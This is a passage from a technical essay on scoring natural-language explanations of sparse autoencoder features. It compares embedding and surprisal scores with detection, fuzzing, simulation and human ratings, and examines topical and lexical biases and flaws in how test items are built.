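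"Various unrelated sentences" avoids this problem but may have a milder one. Web text includes code, addresses, tables and lists of links, and the word "sentences" could make the model assign too much probability to prose. Any explanation that doesn't imply prose would then score slightly better on all non-prose contexts, as with the chat logs above.

One could instead estimate the marginal probability directly, by averaging the probability of the context over the explanations of $K$ other features:

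$$\hat p(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(c\mid z_k)$$

One lucky match can dominate the average. Suppose $K$ is 20, and one of the 20 explanations happens to fit the context and makes it 10 nats more probable than the others do. The log of the average then rises by about 7 nats, and the information value of the explanation under test falls by the same amount. With 100,000 explanations, the same match would raise the log of the average by only 0.2 nats, but computing 100,000 losses per context is impractical.

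A precaution that takes less work is to keep the default and run the same test on explanations taken at random from other features. If those explanations regularly score 0.6 on a feature, its baseline is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The formula for the information value uses the log-probability of the whole context, which is a sum over tokens. But the same paper's appendix describes the computation using cross-entropy loss, which software normally reports as an average. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the delphi library, says only that surprisal scoring "computes the loss over some examples" with a base model.

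If all contexts have the same number of tokens, summing the gains over tokens and averaging them rank the contexts identically and give the same AUROC, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. But the contexts are 32 tokens long under the tokenizer of the model being studied, which in most of the paper is Google's Gemma 2 9B. The scorer, Llama, splits text differently, so the same contexts can be slightly longer or shorter for it. For example, a context with a gain of 6.0 nats over 30 Llama tokens ranks below one with 6.3 nats over 35 tokens by sum, but above it by average, at 0.20 nats per token against 0.18. The sum corresponds to PMI. With lengths this similar, the choice should change the order of few pairs.

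Restricting the loss to the context matters more. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the evaluation software made by the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a scorer that counts every token of a prompt from one that counts only the target tokens at the end. Surprisal scoring needs the second kind. Summing over the whole prompt would be harmless, because the explanation's tokens would add the same constant to every context, but averaging over it would distort the score. The explanation is usually longer than the default, so the two losses would have different denominators, and their difference would partly reflect the raw predictability of the text.

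### Which model should do the predicting?

A base model is the natural choice because the contexts are excerpts of web text, which base models are trained to predict. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to write helpful replies, which changes the probabilities they assign to other text. They also normally receive text wrapped in markers that show who is speaking. UK AISI recommends sending raw text without these markers when measuring log-probabilities, because they would distort the results. Paulo and colleagues also chose a base model for intervention scoring, saying that base models are better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities better match how often things actually happen.

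The choice of base model may also matter. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025), in *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, measured how much surprisal varies within sets of image captions. With a simple model trained on captions as the scorer, human captions varied about twice as much as machine-written ones. With a general language model, the same captions gave the opposite result. They compared raw surprisals. Subtracting a default should remove some of the dependence on the scorer, because a word with unusually high surprisal under one model will have high surprisal with both prompts.

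The score probably still depends somewhat on the choice of scorer. PVI also involves a subtraction, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models agreed on it more for some tasks than others. The correlations between models were above 0.80 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on one about whether sentences are grammatical. Model size seems to matter too. Lu and colleagues compared their values with how far human annotators agreed on each example, assuming that examples people disagree about are harder. The correlation was mostly positive, as expected, for models above 7 billion parameters, but mostly negative for smaller ones. This favours a large scorer, though none of these experiments involved feature explanations.

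Surprisal scoring also requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of leading closed models don't make these available, so the scorer has to be a model with open weights.

### One active token among thirty-two

A feature may be active on only one of a context's 32 tokens, but the information value sums the log-probability changes on all of them. Tokens with larger changes count for more in this sum, whereas Stella's average weights all tokens equally. If the explanation raises the probability of the active token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, that token alone contributes 4.6 nats.

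The other 31 tokens still add noise. Suppose the explanation gives the active token a gain of 3 nats, and the gains on the other tokens are random and independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The noise partly cancels, and the AUROC is about 0.90. If the standard deviation is 1 nat instead, the AUROC drops to 0.65, even though the explanation is just as good.

Some features also leave little room for gain. A probability can't go above 1, so the gain on a token can't exceed its surprisal after the default. A rare name with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could gain up to 9.2 nats, but a "the" with a probability of 0.4 could gain at most 0.9 nats, even from a perfect explanation. A correct explanation of a feature for common grammatical words could therefore easily score close to chance.

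A token's position probably matters as well. The model processes the context from left to right, and the earlier tokens soon make its subject clear. After "Patriots", a model that started from the default will assign football words nearly as much probability as one that started from the explanation. Naming the subject should therefore help mostly with the first few tokens, and it may help very little with an active token near the end of a context.

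The gain can come entirely from tokens other than the active one. If an explanation gets the subject right and this makes each of the other 31 tokens 0.1 nats easier to predict, the total gain is 3.1 nats, slightly more than the gain from the active token in the example above. An explanation could gain that much while being wrong about which token the feature is active on, which may be part of why surprisal scores agree much better with embedding scores than with simulation.

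## How far the cheap scores agree with human and model judgements

Paulo and colleagues compared embedding and surprisal scores with detection, fuzzing and simulation scores on the same 800 explanations, and with human ratings of 81 explanations.

### Five scores for 800 explanations

The 800 explanations describe features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, all taken from the SAE with 131,000 features. Each explanation went through all five tests on the usual 200 contexts. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B did the simulation, detection and fuzzing.

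Paulo and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of scores, which compares only how the two scores rank the explanations. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

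With 800 explanations, the 95% interval around each figure extends at most 0.07 either way, so chance does not explain the large differences in the table. A few extreme scores don't explain them either, because the ordinary (Pearson) correlations are all within 0.02 of the figures shown.

Embedding and surprisal scores agree with each other more closely than any other pair of scores. They also agree fairly well with detection, in which a model judges whole contexts. They agree much less with fuzzing and least with simulation, the two scores that depend on which tokens are active. Paulo and colleagues interpret the table the same way.

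Sampling noise in the embedding scores is too small to account for this. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the scores of the standard explanations in the test bed have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so noise would make up only around 5% of the variance.

The table also makes it possible to ask whether embedding scores carry any information about the token-level scores beyond what detection already provides. The partial correlation of $x$ and $y$, holding $w$ fixed, is

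$$r_{xy\cdot w}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xw}\,r_{yw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xw}^2)(1-r_{yw}^2)}}$$

With detection held fixed, the partial correlation between embedding and simulation scores is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.44)/0.63, or −0.05, so a higher embedding score doesn't predict a higher simulation score among explanations that do equally well on detection. The partial correlation with fuzzing is about −0.2 for embedding and about −0.3 for surprisal. Of two explanations with the same detection score, the one with the higher embedding or surprisal score therefore tends to be slightly worse at identifying the tokens.

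The embedding score compares vectors and the surprisal score compares probabilities, but the two still have a partial correlation of 0.63 when the detection score is held fixed. Both therefore reflect something that detection doesn't measure, probably the subject matter of the texts.

Surprisal's correlation with embedding, 0.79, is the highest in the table, and its average correlation with the other four scores is 0.47, compared with 0.41 for simulation. Paulo and colleagues call surprisal the score "with the least correlation with the others", which is fair only if "the others" are the scores based on human or model judgements. They give this as a reason to think their setup could be improved, but surprisal's low correlations with those scores could also mean that it measures much the same thing as embedding scoring.

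Llama may also be partly to blame for the weak agreement with simulation, because predicting a feature's activation on every token is hard. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator:

| Correlation with simulation | Llama simulates | Claude simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
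| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four correlations rose by 0.06 to 0.08, so a better simulator helps a little but doesn't narrow the gap between fuzzing and embedding. Llama's correlations are lower here than on the 800 explanations, and Paulo and colleagues expect that Claude's would also be higher on a larger set. With 100 features, the confidence interval around 0.21 runs from 0.01 to 0.39.

### What people thought of the explanations

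Correlations between automatic scores can't show which score is right, so Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well an explanation fitted a context, from 1 to 4. A 1 meant that the explanation had nothing to do with the text, a 2 that it was vaguely related, and a 3 that it was incomplete but present in the text. A 4 meant "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". Each explanation's rating is an average over at least five contexts, from a total of about 700.

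The correlations below are theirs. The intervals are not in the paper, but Fisher's transformation gives a good approximation. It converts a correlation $r$ into

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ explanations. With $n=81$ the standard error is 0.113. For embedding, $r=0.32$ gives $z=0.332$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.110 and 0.553, and converting these back gives correlations of 0.11 and 0.50.

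| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

(The true intervals are slightly wider, because the formula is for Pearson correlations.)

Although the intervals for detection and embedding overlap a little, 81 explanations are enough to conclude that detection agrees with these ratings better than embedding scoring does. The difference in $z$ is 0.346, which would be 2.2 standard errors if the two correlations came from separate samples. But they come from the same explanations and ratings, and the two scores are themselves correlated, so much of the sampling error cancels. If the correlation between the scores is 0.71, as in the larger comparison, the difference is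 about 3.6 standard errors.

These results don't show whether embedding or surprisal agrees better, since 0.32 and 0.34 are practically the same. It is also unclear whether fuzzing beats detection, because the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. How well embedding agrees with human ratings is very uncertain too. A correlation of 0.11 would make the score nearly useless as a stand-in for a human rater, while 0.50 would make it a decent rough guide.

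### Did the human question favour the token-level scores?

The top ratings on the scale concern the activation of tokens, but embedding and surprisal scoring don't use the position of the active token. An explanation that describes the right kind of text but misses the token could get a high embedding score and only a 2 or a 3 from a careful rater. To that extent, the rating question disadvantages embedding and surprisal scores.

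However, the wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. If it were, simulation, which depends more on individual tokens than any other score, should have been well ahead of detection, which also works from unmarked text. Simulation reached only 0.60, and detection reached 0.59.

A better explanation is that detection can pick up some token-level information even when the active tokens aren't marked. Given the explanation "the word stop after don't", a language model can search the context for those words, and it will usually find the active token if there is one. Stella can't do this, because it embeds the context separately from the explanation.

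The ratings also probably fail to penalise explanations that are too broad. A rating of 4 only makes sense if the feature is active in the context, so the raters probably saw activating contexts and few or no others. In that case, "the word stop" would still get good ratings as an explanation of the "don't stop" feature. Embedding, surprisal and detection scores, by contrast, depend partly on texts in which the feature is inactive.

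People can judge whether a feature activates on a whole text. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies a medical search system, five medical experts read a passage and a description of a neuron, and said on a four-point scale whether the neuron would activate. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels and gave the correct classification for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 neurons came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so these were easy cases. Still, questions about whole texts would test embedding and surprisal scores more fairly than questions about tokens, and nobody seems to have compared these scores with answers to such questions.

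Disagreement among the raters could also lower the correlations. Paulo and colleagues don't report how much their raters disagreed. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Disagreement that small would barely lower the correlations. If the raters of the 81 explanations were much less consistent, all five correlations would be too low by roughly the same factor, so the correlation for embedding would still be little more than half that for detection.

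Even a good automatic score should also not be expected to reach a correlation of 1. *C²R* (2026) had three people do the same prediction task as a language model, GPT-5-mini, on 30 features. The model and the people gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from their answers had a correlation of only 0.74. When most features get similar scores, one or two different answers can change a feature's place in the ranking. By that standard, 0.69 for fuzzing is about as high as one could hope for, and 0.32 is still low.

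### Are the judged scores a sound yardstick?

A weak correlation with simulation or fuzzing is evidence against embedding and surprisal scores only if simulation and fuzzing are trustworthy. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that they are.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score when a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter. They used SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment. They tried four collections of text, five random draws of the activating examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation. They used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

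They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that a given feature always gets the same score. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. Each cell below shows the Pythia figure first, then the Apertus figure.

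| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores stay stable when only the wording of the explanation changes. Fuzzing scores do not, which is a concern because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. All three scores change substantially when a new set of examples is drawn. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 each time.

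Van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text. A low ICC for the text collection is less concerning when the collections differ in kind, since a feature for programming terms may really behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub.

These figures probably make the scores behind the 800-explanation table look less stable than they are. Detection in this study used ten activating and ten non-activating texts per feature, a tenth of the number that Paulo and colleagues used. The features also differed less from each other. Within each draw on Pythia, detection scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 across features, whereas the spread in Paulo and colleagues' test bed corresponds to about 0.16.

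The ICC depends on how much the true scores vary across features as well as on the error. Suppose the error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the ICC is 0.14. If they have a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC is 0.90.

The simulation results also look odd because the average score on Pythia moved from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Drawing examples separately for more than 200 features should move the average by only about 0.02, so something else must have differed between the runs. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the simulation prompt in its appendix calls for one number per text, so it is unclear how closely this test matches the simulation that Bills and colleagues introduced.

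The human study gives a rough lower bound on each score's reliability, because a score's correlation with an independent measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human ratings implies a reliability of at least 0.48, and detection's 0.59 implies at least 0.35. Both bounds are higher than the ICCs for new draws in the table above. With 81 explanations this is only suggestive, but the difference is expected because scores based on 200 contexts should be more reliable than scores based on 20.

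Van der Ben and colleagues say that they studied reliability, not validity, with one scorer and one layer per model. They did not test embedding or surprisal scoring. Embedding scores would also be noisy with small samples. With ten contexts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative explanation has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for 100 of each.

### Scoring well without the explanation

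The other reason for doubt is a shortcut that Chen found in Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, where checking whether the middle token is marked works better than reading the explanation. When the software builds the items, it cuts each activating context to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the middle token is nearly always active and marked. A non-activating context has no active tokens, so the software marks arbitrary ones. Because it resets its random number generator each time, the marks fall in the same places in every non-activating context for a feature, and almost never on the middle token.

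To rebuild the marks, Chen had to guess which version of the code Neuronpedia had run. If the marks in non-activating contexts were instead placed at random, the rule's balanced accuracy would fall from 0.979 to 0.880, and it would beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs. However, non-activating contexts also have more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9, which is why the rule that only counts marks does so well.

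The current version of delphi has a similar flaw. In items that Chen built with its default settings, every non-activating context is marked at the same position, while only 4.3% of activating contexts are marked there. Answering "no" whenever that position is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

Fuzzing scores depend at least partly on the explanation. In the test bed of Paulo and colleagues, random explanations scored close to chance, but a scorer that relied only on the marks would have given them high scores too. Repeating the test with a wrong explanation is therefore a good check on any fuzzing score.

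Flaws in the items affect correlations between scores more if they change the order of the features than if they raise every score. Chen tested this for simulation on 49 features, using a commercial model called Jev. Its average score fell from 0.48 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets to 0.33 on longer windows cut at random offsets. The two sets of scores still had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and Chen concluded that the test had not shown any harm to the ranking. The test used one scorer and one SAE, and it changed the length of the text as well as the centring.

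Simulation is also a less pure test of token-level accuracy than its definition suggests, because a simulator can get a respectable score by telling strongly activating sequences from random ones, without finding the active token in any of them. OpenAI's published test sets for neurons mix the two kinds of sequence and list the five strongest first. Predicting activity on every token of the first five, and nowhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used this method.

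Embedding and surprisal scoring should be immune to shortcuts that use marks, because neither method puts marks in the contexts. Detection doesn't use marks either, and in Chen's tests of it, Jev reached a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504, about chance, with shuffled ones. Chen didn't test embedding or surprisal scoring, so it is an inference that they also depend on having the right explanation, but the near-chance embedding scores of random explanations support it.

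Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to pick the explainer's examples and the test examples. For every feature, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test contexts. This overlap could inflate any of the five scores, even when the text is unmarked.

### Errors that the judged scores miss

Detection and fuzzing can miss some errors even when the items are sound. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested scoring methods on 80 artificial features whose correct explanations were known. It paired each correct explanation with a false one that named the right trigger but swapped the conditions for high and medium activation. It then measured how often each method preferred the correct explanation, counting a tie as half. The paper's own method beat binary detection by 0.42 and a version of fuzzing by 0.76. Since the maximum score is 1, detection scored at most 0.58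 and fuzzing at most 0.24. This is a harsh test for methods that only check whether a feature is active, and Paulo and colleagues deliberately ignored activation strength. Still, two explanations can both do well on detection and fuzzing even though one of them is wrong about when the feature is strongly active.

Detection also doesn't test whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes dividing a detection score by the number of features that have the same explanation. In one published set of annotations, this would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, because 101 features share that explanation. The explanation may be true of all of them without showing how they differ.

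Embedding and surprisal scoring are unlikely to do better than detection on either problem. Both methods treat strong and weak activations alike, and random non-activating contexts will rarely include texts that activate a near-identical feature. A high correlation with detection can therefore partly reflect weaknesses the methods share.

### How to read a correlation of 0.32

A rank correlation is easier to interpret as the share of randomly chosen pairs of explanations that a score ranks in the same order as human raters. If the scores and ratings roughly follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.32 means that embedding scoring matches the human order for about 61% of pairs, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is 71% for detection and 75% for fuzzing.

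Which correlation matters depends on what the score is for. For finding out which texts activate a feature, the most relevant is the correlation with detection, which is 0.71 for embedding and 0.62 for surprisal. Both scores agree poorly with fuzzing and simulation, the token-level tests that matter for identifying which word is responsible, but this isn't evidence that the scores fail at judging whole contexts.

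The correlation between embedding and detection scores also depends on how much the explanations vary in quality. All 800 came from a pipeline that usually produces sensible explanations. Random explanations score near chance on both, so adding a few hundred would probably raise the correlation. A score that ranks decent explanations poorly can still be useful for spotting terrible ones, which is what a low-compute filter would be for.

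All of these correlations also compare explanations of different features, and a researcher often wants to choose between two explanations of the same one. Suppose some features are much easier for an embedding model than others, and this alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.12. Suppose the quality of the explanation adds an independent component with a standard deviation of 0.04. The correlation between score and quality is then

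$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.12^2+0.04^2}}\approx0.32$$

Yet in this example the better of two explanations of the same feature always gets the higher score.

The embedding score could also be useless for choosing between two explanations of the same feature and still produce a correlation of 0.32 across features. Features about concrete subjects such as football may tend to get both good explanations and high embedding scores, whatever the exact wording of the explanation.

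The published correlations don't distinguish between these cases. An experiment could do so by having people rate several explanations of each feature and comparing their ranking with the ranking by embedding score. The human ratings would account for almost all of the cost.

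## Why the scores follow topic and wording more than the active token

Embedding and surprisal scores agree much better with each other than with tests that depend on the active token. An explanation can do well on both scores for at least three distinct reasons that have little to do with where the feature is active.

A score has a topical bias if it rises when an explanation names the subject of the texts, even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. It has a lexical bias if it rises when an explanation uses the same words as the texts. It is insensitive to the active token if it would stay the same were the feature active on a different token in the same texts, as in the earlier example of "tight" and "end".

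Suppose a feature is active on the word "not" in court judgments. A topical bias would raise the score of the explanation "legal rulings", which matches the subject of the text. Because most judgments contain the word "court", a lexical bias would raise the score of the incorrect explanation "the word 'court'".

Some correct explanations should share words with the texts they describe. For example, "the word 'not' in court judgments" is correct and should match texts that contain "not". Shared wording biases the scores when it raises the score of a wrong explanation, or when a correct explanation scores below a wrong one because it uses different words. Topic and wording are also hard to separate, since texts on one subject tend to share a vocabulary.

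### Where the biases come from

Most of a context's 32 tokens relate to its subject, and only one or two may be active, so the subject influences Stella's single vector far more than the active tokens do. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "pollution effect" in search, where a single vector represents a relevant sentence less well when unrelated text surrounds it.

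An explanation is also a different kind of text from the contexts it describes. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for "an architect designing a building". A sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater matches the query, but ordinary sentence embeddings put the query closer to a general remark about how architects work with clients, because the remark resembles the query.

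This problem is extreme for grammatical explanations. The text most similar to "subordinating conjunctions" is probably a grammar lesson, even though texts on any topic can contain them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained an encoder on Wikipedia sentences and GPT-3's descriptions of them, with five misleading descriptions per sentence as negatives. An encoder like theirs might suit embedding scoring better than Stella, although their descriptions cover what a sentence says rather than its grammar.

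The lexical bias in surprisal scoring likely comes from an effect that Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they found that language models raise the probability of any token that has already occurred in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. When they put the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" became a more probable answer.

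Such tokens typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and Niu and colleagues report increases by a factor of 10 to 100, a gain of 2.3 to 4.6 nats. Surprisal scoring sums the gains over all tokens, so one shared word could raise a context's information value as much as a correct description of the active token.

Subtracting the default doesn't remove this effect, because the default lacks the explanation's words. The subtraction should remove most of the entrainment from the solved examples in the prompt, since those examples appear with both the explanation and the default. Repetition inside the context also limits the effect. Once a recipe has used the word "cups", the next "cups" is more probable whichever description came first.

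Topic has its own effect, which seems to grow with model size. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how much a sentence's average log-probability per token changes when the prompt contains an opinion on a survey question. In the Qwen3 models, the gain for an exact repeat of the opinion fell from 3.91 with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 with 32 billion. The opposite opinion on the same question also gained, even though it was not in the prompt. In four model families, this gain rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

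Liu and Chu conclude that small models depend more on copying tokens and large models more on topic and style. If so, a 70-billion-parameter scorer should have a stronger topical bias and a somewhat weaker lexical one than a small scorer. The sizes of these effects won't carry over directly, because a full opinion gives a model much more information than a one-line explanation does.

### Two features with opposite results

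Paulo and colleagues describe two features for which embedding and simulation scores disagree sharply. They don't give surprisal scores for either.

Feature 8 of layer 24 is active on "plus". Its explanation begins "Prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions in text" and later mentions simple addition. The explanation's simulation score is 0.73, but its embedding score is only 0.43, about what a poor random explanation gets.

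One activating context is about "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". Another mentions potato bread for ANZAC Day, and a third advertises an interview with a comics artist. These texts are on unrelated subjects and share only the word "plus", which the explanation doesn't contain. A simulator can go through the context token by token and recognise "plus" as a word for addition, and in the example about costs it correctly picked out only that word. Stella instead compares a vector for an abstract statement about logic with vectors for texts about building work, baking and comics.

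The score of 0.43 is weak evidence that the explanation is misleading, because it is less than two standard deviations below chance with 200 contexts, and the researchers picked this example for its disagreement. The explanation could also be better worded. "The word 'plus' used to add an item" would be shorter and more exact, and it would probably get a higher embedding score, partly because it contains the word.

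Feature 10 of layer 16 has the opposite pattern, with an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Its explanation describes words that join clauses or express direction or movement, often within a series of events. In one activating context, a message gives someone three months "to close down", and then "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak." The feature is active in "to close down", but the simulator missed this and marked "waited" and the "to" before "speak" instead. Both of those words fit the explanation, which is broad enough to cover many tokens in any story.

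Paulo and colleagues say the embedding model correctly identified that most of the activating sentences mention motion. That may be right, but the passage about Mr. Smith describes little movement. It is a narrative, and the explanation also mentions a sequence of actions or events. The embedding score could therefore come from distinguishing stories from the adverts, lists and news reports in a random sample of web text. An easy test would be to score "passages from stories" as an explanation of the same feature. If it also got about 0.74, the words about direction and movement would be adding nothing to the score.

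Either way, 0.74 is not evidence that the explanation identifies the right words.

Detection can fail in a related way when the active token is common. Feature 2 of layer 8 has a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of 0.43. Its explanation is about verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the feature is active on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". It isn't active in a sentence containing "is better in the long run". Both sentences contain "is", so without marks on the tokens the scorer has little information to tell them apart. Embedding and surprisal scoring have the same problem.

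### Four explanations of one feature

A small set of explanations for one feature would show the biases more clearly than examples from a real pipeline. Suppose a feature is active on units of measure that stand between a number and the thing measured, such as "cups" in "2 cups of flour". Suppose also that most of its activating contexts come from recipes, where such units are common, and that the non-activating contexts are random. The ranks in this table are predictions from the mechanisms above, not measurements.

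| Explanation | Is it right? | Predicted embedding rank | Predicted surprisal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nouns for a unit of quantity, between a number and the noun it measures" | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| "cups, tablespoons, teaspoons, ounces, grams" | Mostly | 1 | 1 |
| "Names of ingredients in recipes" | Right topic, wrong token | 2 | 2 |
| "Texts that do not mention cups, tablespoons or teaspoons" | The reverse of the truth | 3 | 4 |

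The bare list should get the highest embedding score because it shares both words and a subject with the contexts. The explanation about ingredients names the subject. The negated explanation contains three of the right words, and "do not" probably changes its vector very little, so it could easily come second. The accurate explanation has no cooking words, and its vector is likely to be close to those of texts about grammar or measurement.

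The list should also do best on surprisal scoring, since it makes each of its words more probable and the words together suggest cooking. The explanation about ingredients might score higher, though, because it makes "flour", "butter" and "salt" easier to predict, and these make up at least as much of a recipe as the units do. The accurate explanation may help a large model to expect a unit after a number, but the number already makes a unit likely.

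The prediction for the negated explanation is the least certain, and its surprisal score could fall on either side of 0.5. The solved examples in the prompt show the model that sentences fit their descriptions, so a 70-billion-parameter scorer may well lower the probability of "cups" after reading "do not mention cups". But any mention of kitchen measures also makes recipe text more probable, much as the opposite opinion became more probable in Liu and Chu's experiments.

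In detection, a scorer that follows the negated explanation would answer "no" to most activating contexts and "yes" to most others, for an accuracy near zero. An embedding score of 0.8 for the same explanation would clearly show that the score depends on subject and vocabulary, not on the explanation's meaning. The explanation about ingredients might still score well on detection, because recipes contain ingredients as well as units. Catching that error requires fuzzing or simulation.

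### What research on search engines adds

Researchers have looked for similar biases in search engines that use embedding models.

Fayyaz and colleagues built pairs of documents that differ in one respect and checked which one scored higher for a factual question. To test for literal matching, they used different names for the same thing, such as "US" and "United States". Documents that used the same short name as the question scored higher than documents that used the long name. The t-statistics over 250 questions were 14.4 for the model Contriever and 16.6 for the model Dragon+.

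Dividing the t-statistics by the square root of 250 gives average gaps of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the gaps are roughly normal, the literal match scored higher for about 82% and 85% of the questions.

The models also gave higher scores to documents that were short, that repeated the name in the question, or that had the relevant sentence near the start. In the hardest test, one document gave the name twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight models scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases.

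The result on literal matching probably carries over best, because explanations and contexts also often contain different words for the same thing. But that result concerns names, and explanations mostly contain descriptive words. The preference for short documents matters less, since all contexts are about equally long. The position of the active token might matter, but it can vary much less within 32 tokens than within a document of several sentences. The test with eight unrelated sentences is also much harsher than anything in a 32-token context. The study did not test Stella.

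Stronger and more recent evidence on negation comes from *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), which used pairs of nearly identical documents that differ by a negation, with one question to match each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%.

Models that represent each text as a single vector scored between 6.5% and 39%, and all but one were below 25%. A score this far below chance means the model usually ranks the same document first for both questions, regardless of the negation. Models that read the question and the document together mostly did better, scoring up to 65% for dedicated rankers and 77% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Detection has the same advantage over embedding scoring, because the model reads the explanation and the text together.

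Newer embedding models don't seem to have solved the problem. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, rewrote documents to support the opposite of an original claim, then compared both versions' scores for the same query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a recent Jina model did so in 56%, where 50% is chance.

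BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scored the original higher in 84% of those pairs. BM25 only counts words, so the meaning of the negation can't explain this result. The edit may have removed query words or slightly changed the document's length. The pairs are also imperfect, since one of the two people who checked a sample thought that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim.

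In both of these studies the negation is in the documents, but in the constructed example it is in the explanation. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) reports the closest match to the example, a small check in which embedding models often returned similar or identical passages for a query and its negation. This is weak evidence about Stella because the check covered only selected queries in one language, and the researchers suggest that the models had seen too few negations in training.

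Few real explanations are negated as a whole, but many good ones contain an exception, such as "the word 'stop', except in 'bus stop'". If "except" barely changes the embedding, the exception won't improve the score and could even lower it by bringing the explanation closer to texts about buses.

A model that represents style instead of content would be a natural choice for features that depend on form. But *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, finds that models still have a lot of room to improve at separating style from content, though some do better than others. A style model would also be a poor choice for the many features that are about a subject.

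### Why random contexts hide the biases

Random non-activating contexts make topical bias hard to see because they are nearly all about something else. The AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits exactly according to the subject of the non-activating contexts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}+q\,A_{\text{same}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of non-activating contexts that are on the feature's topic. $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC against those contexts, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the AUROC against the rest.

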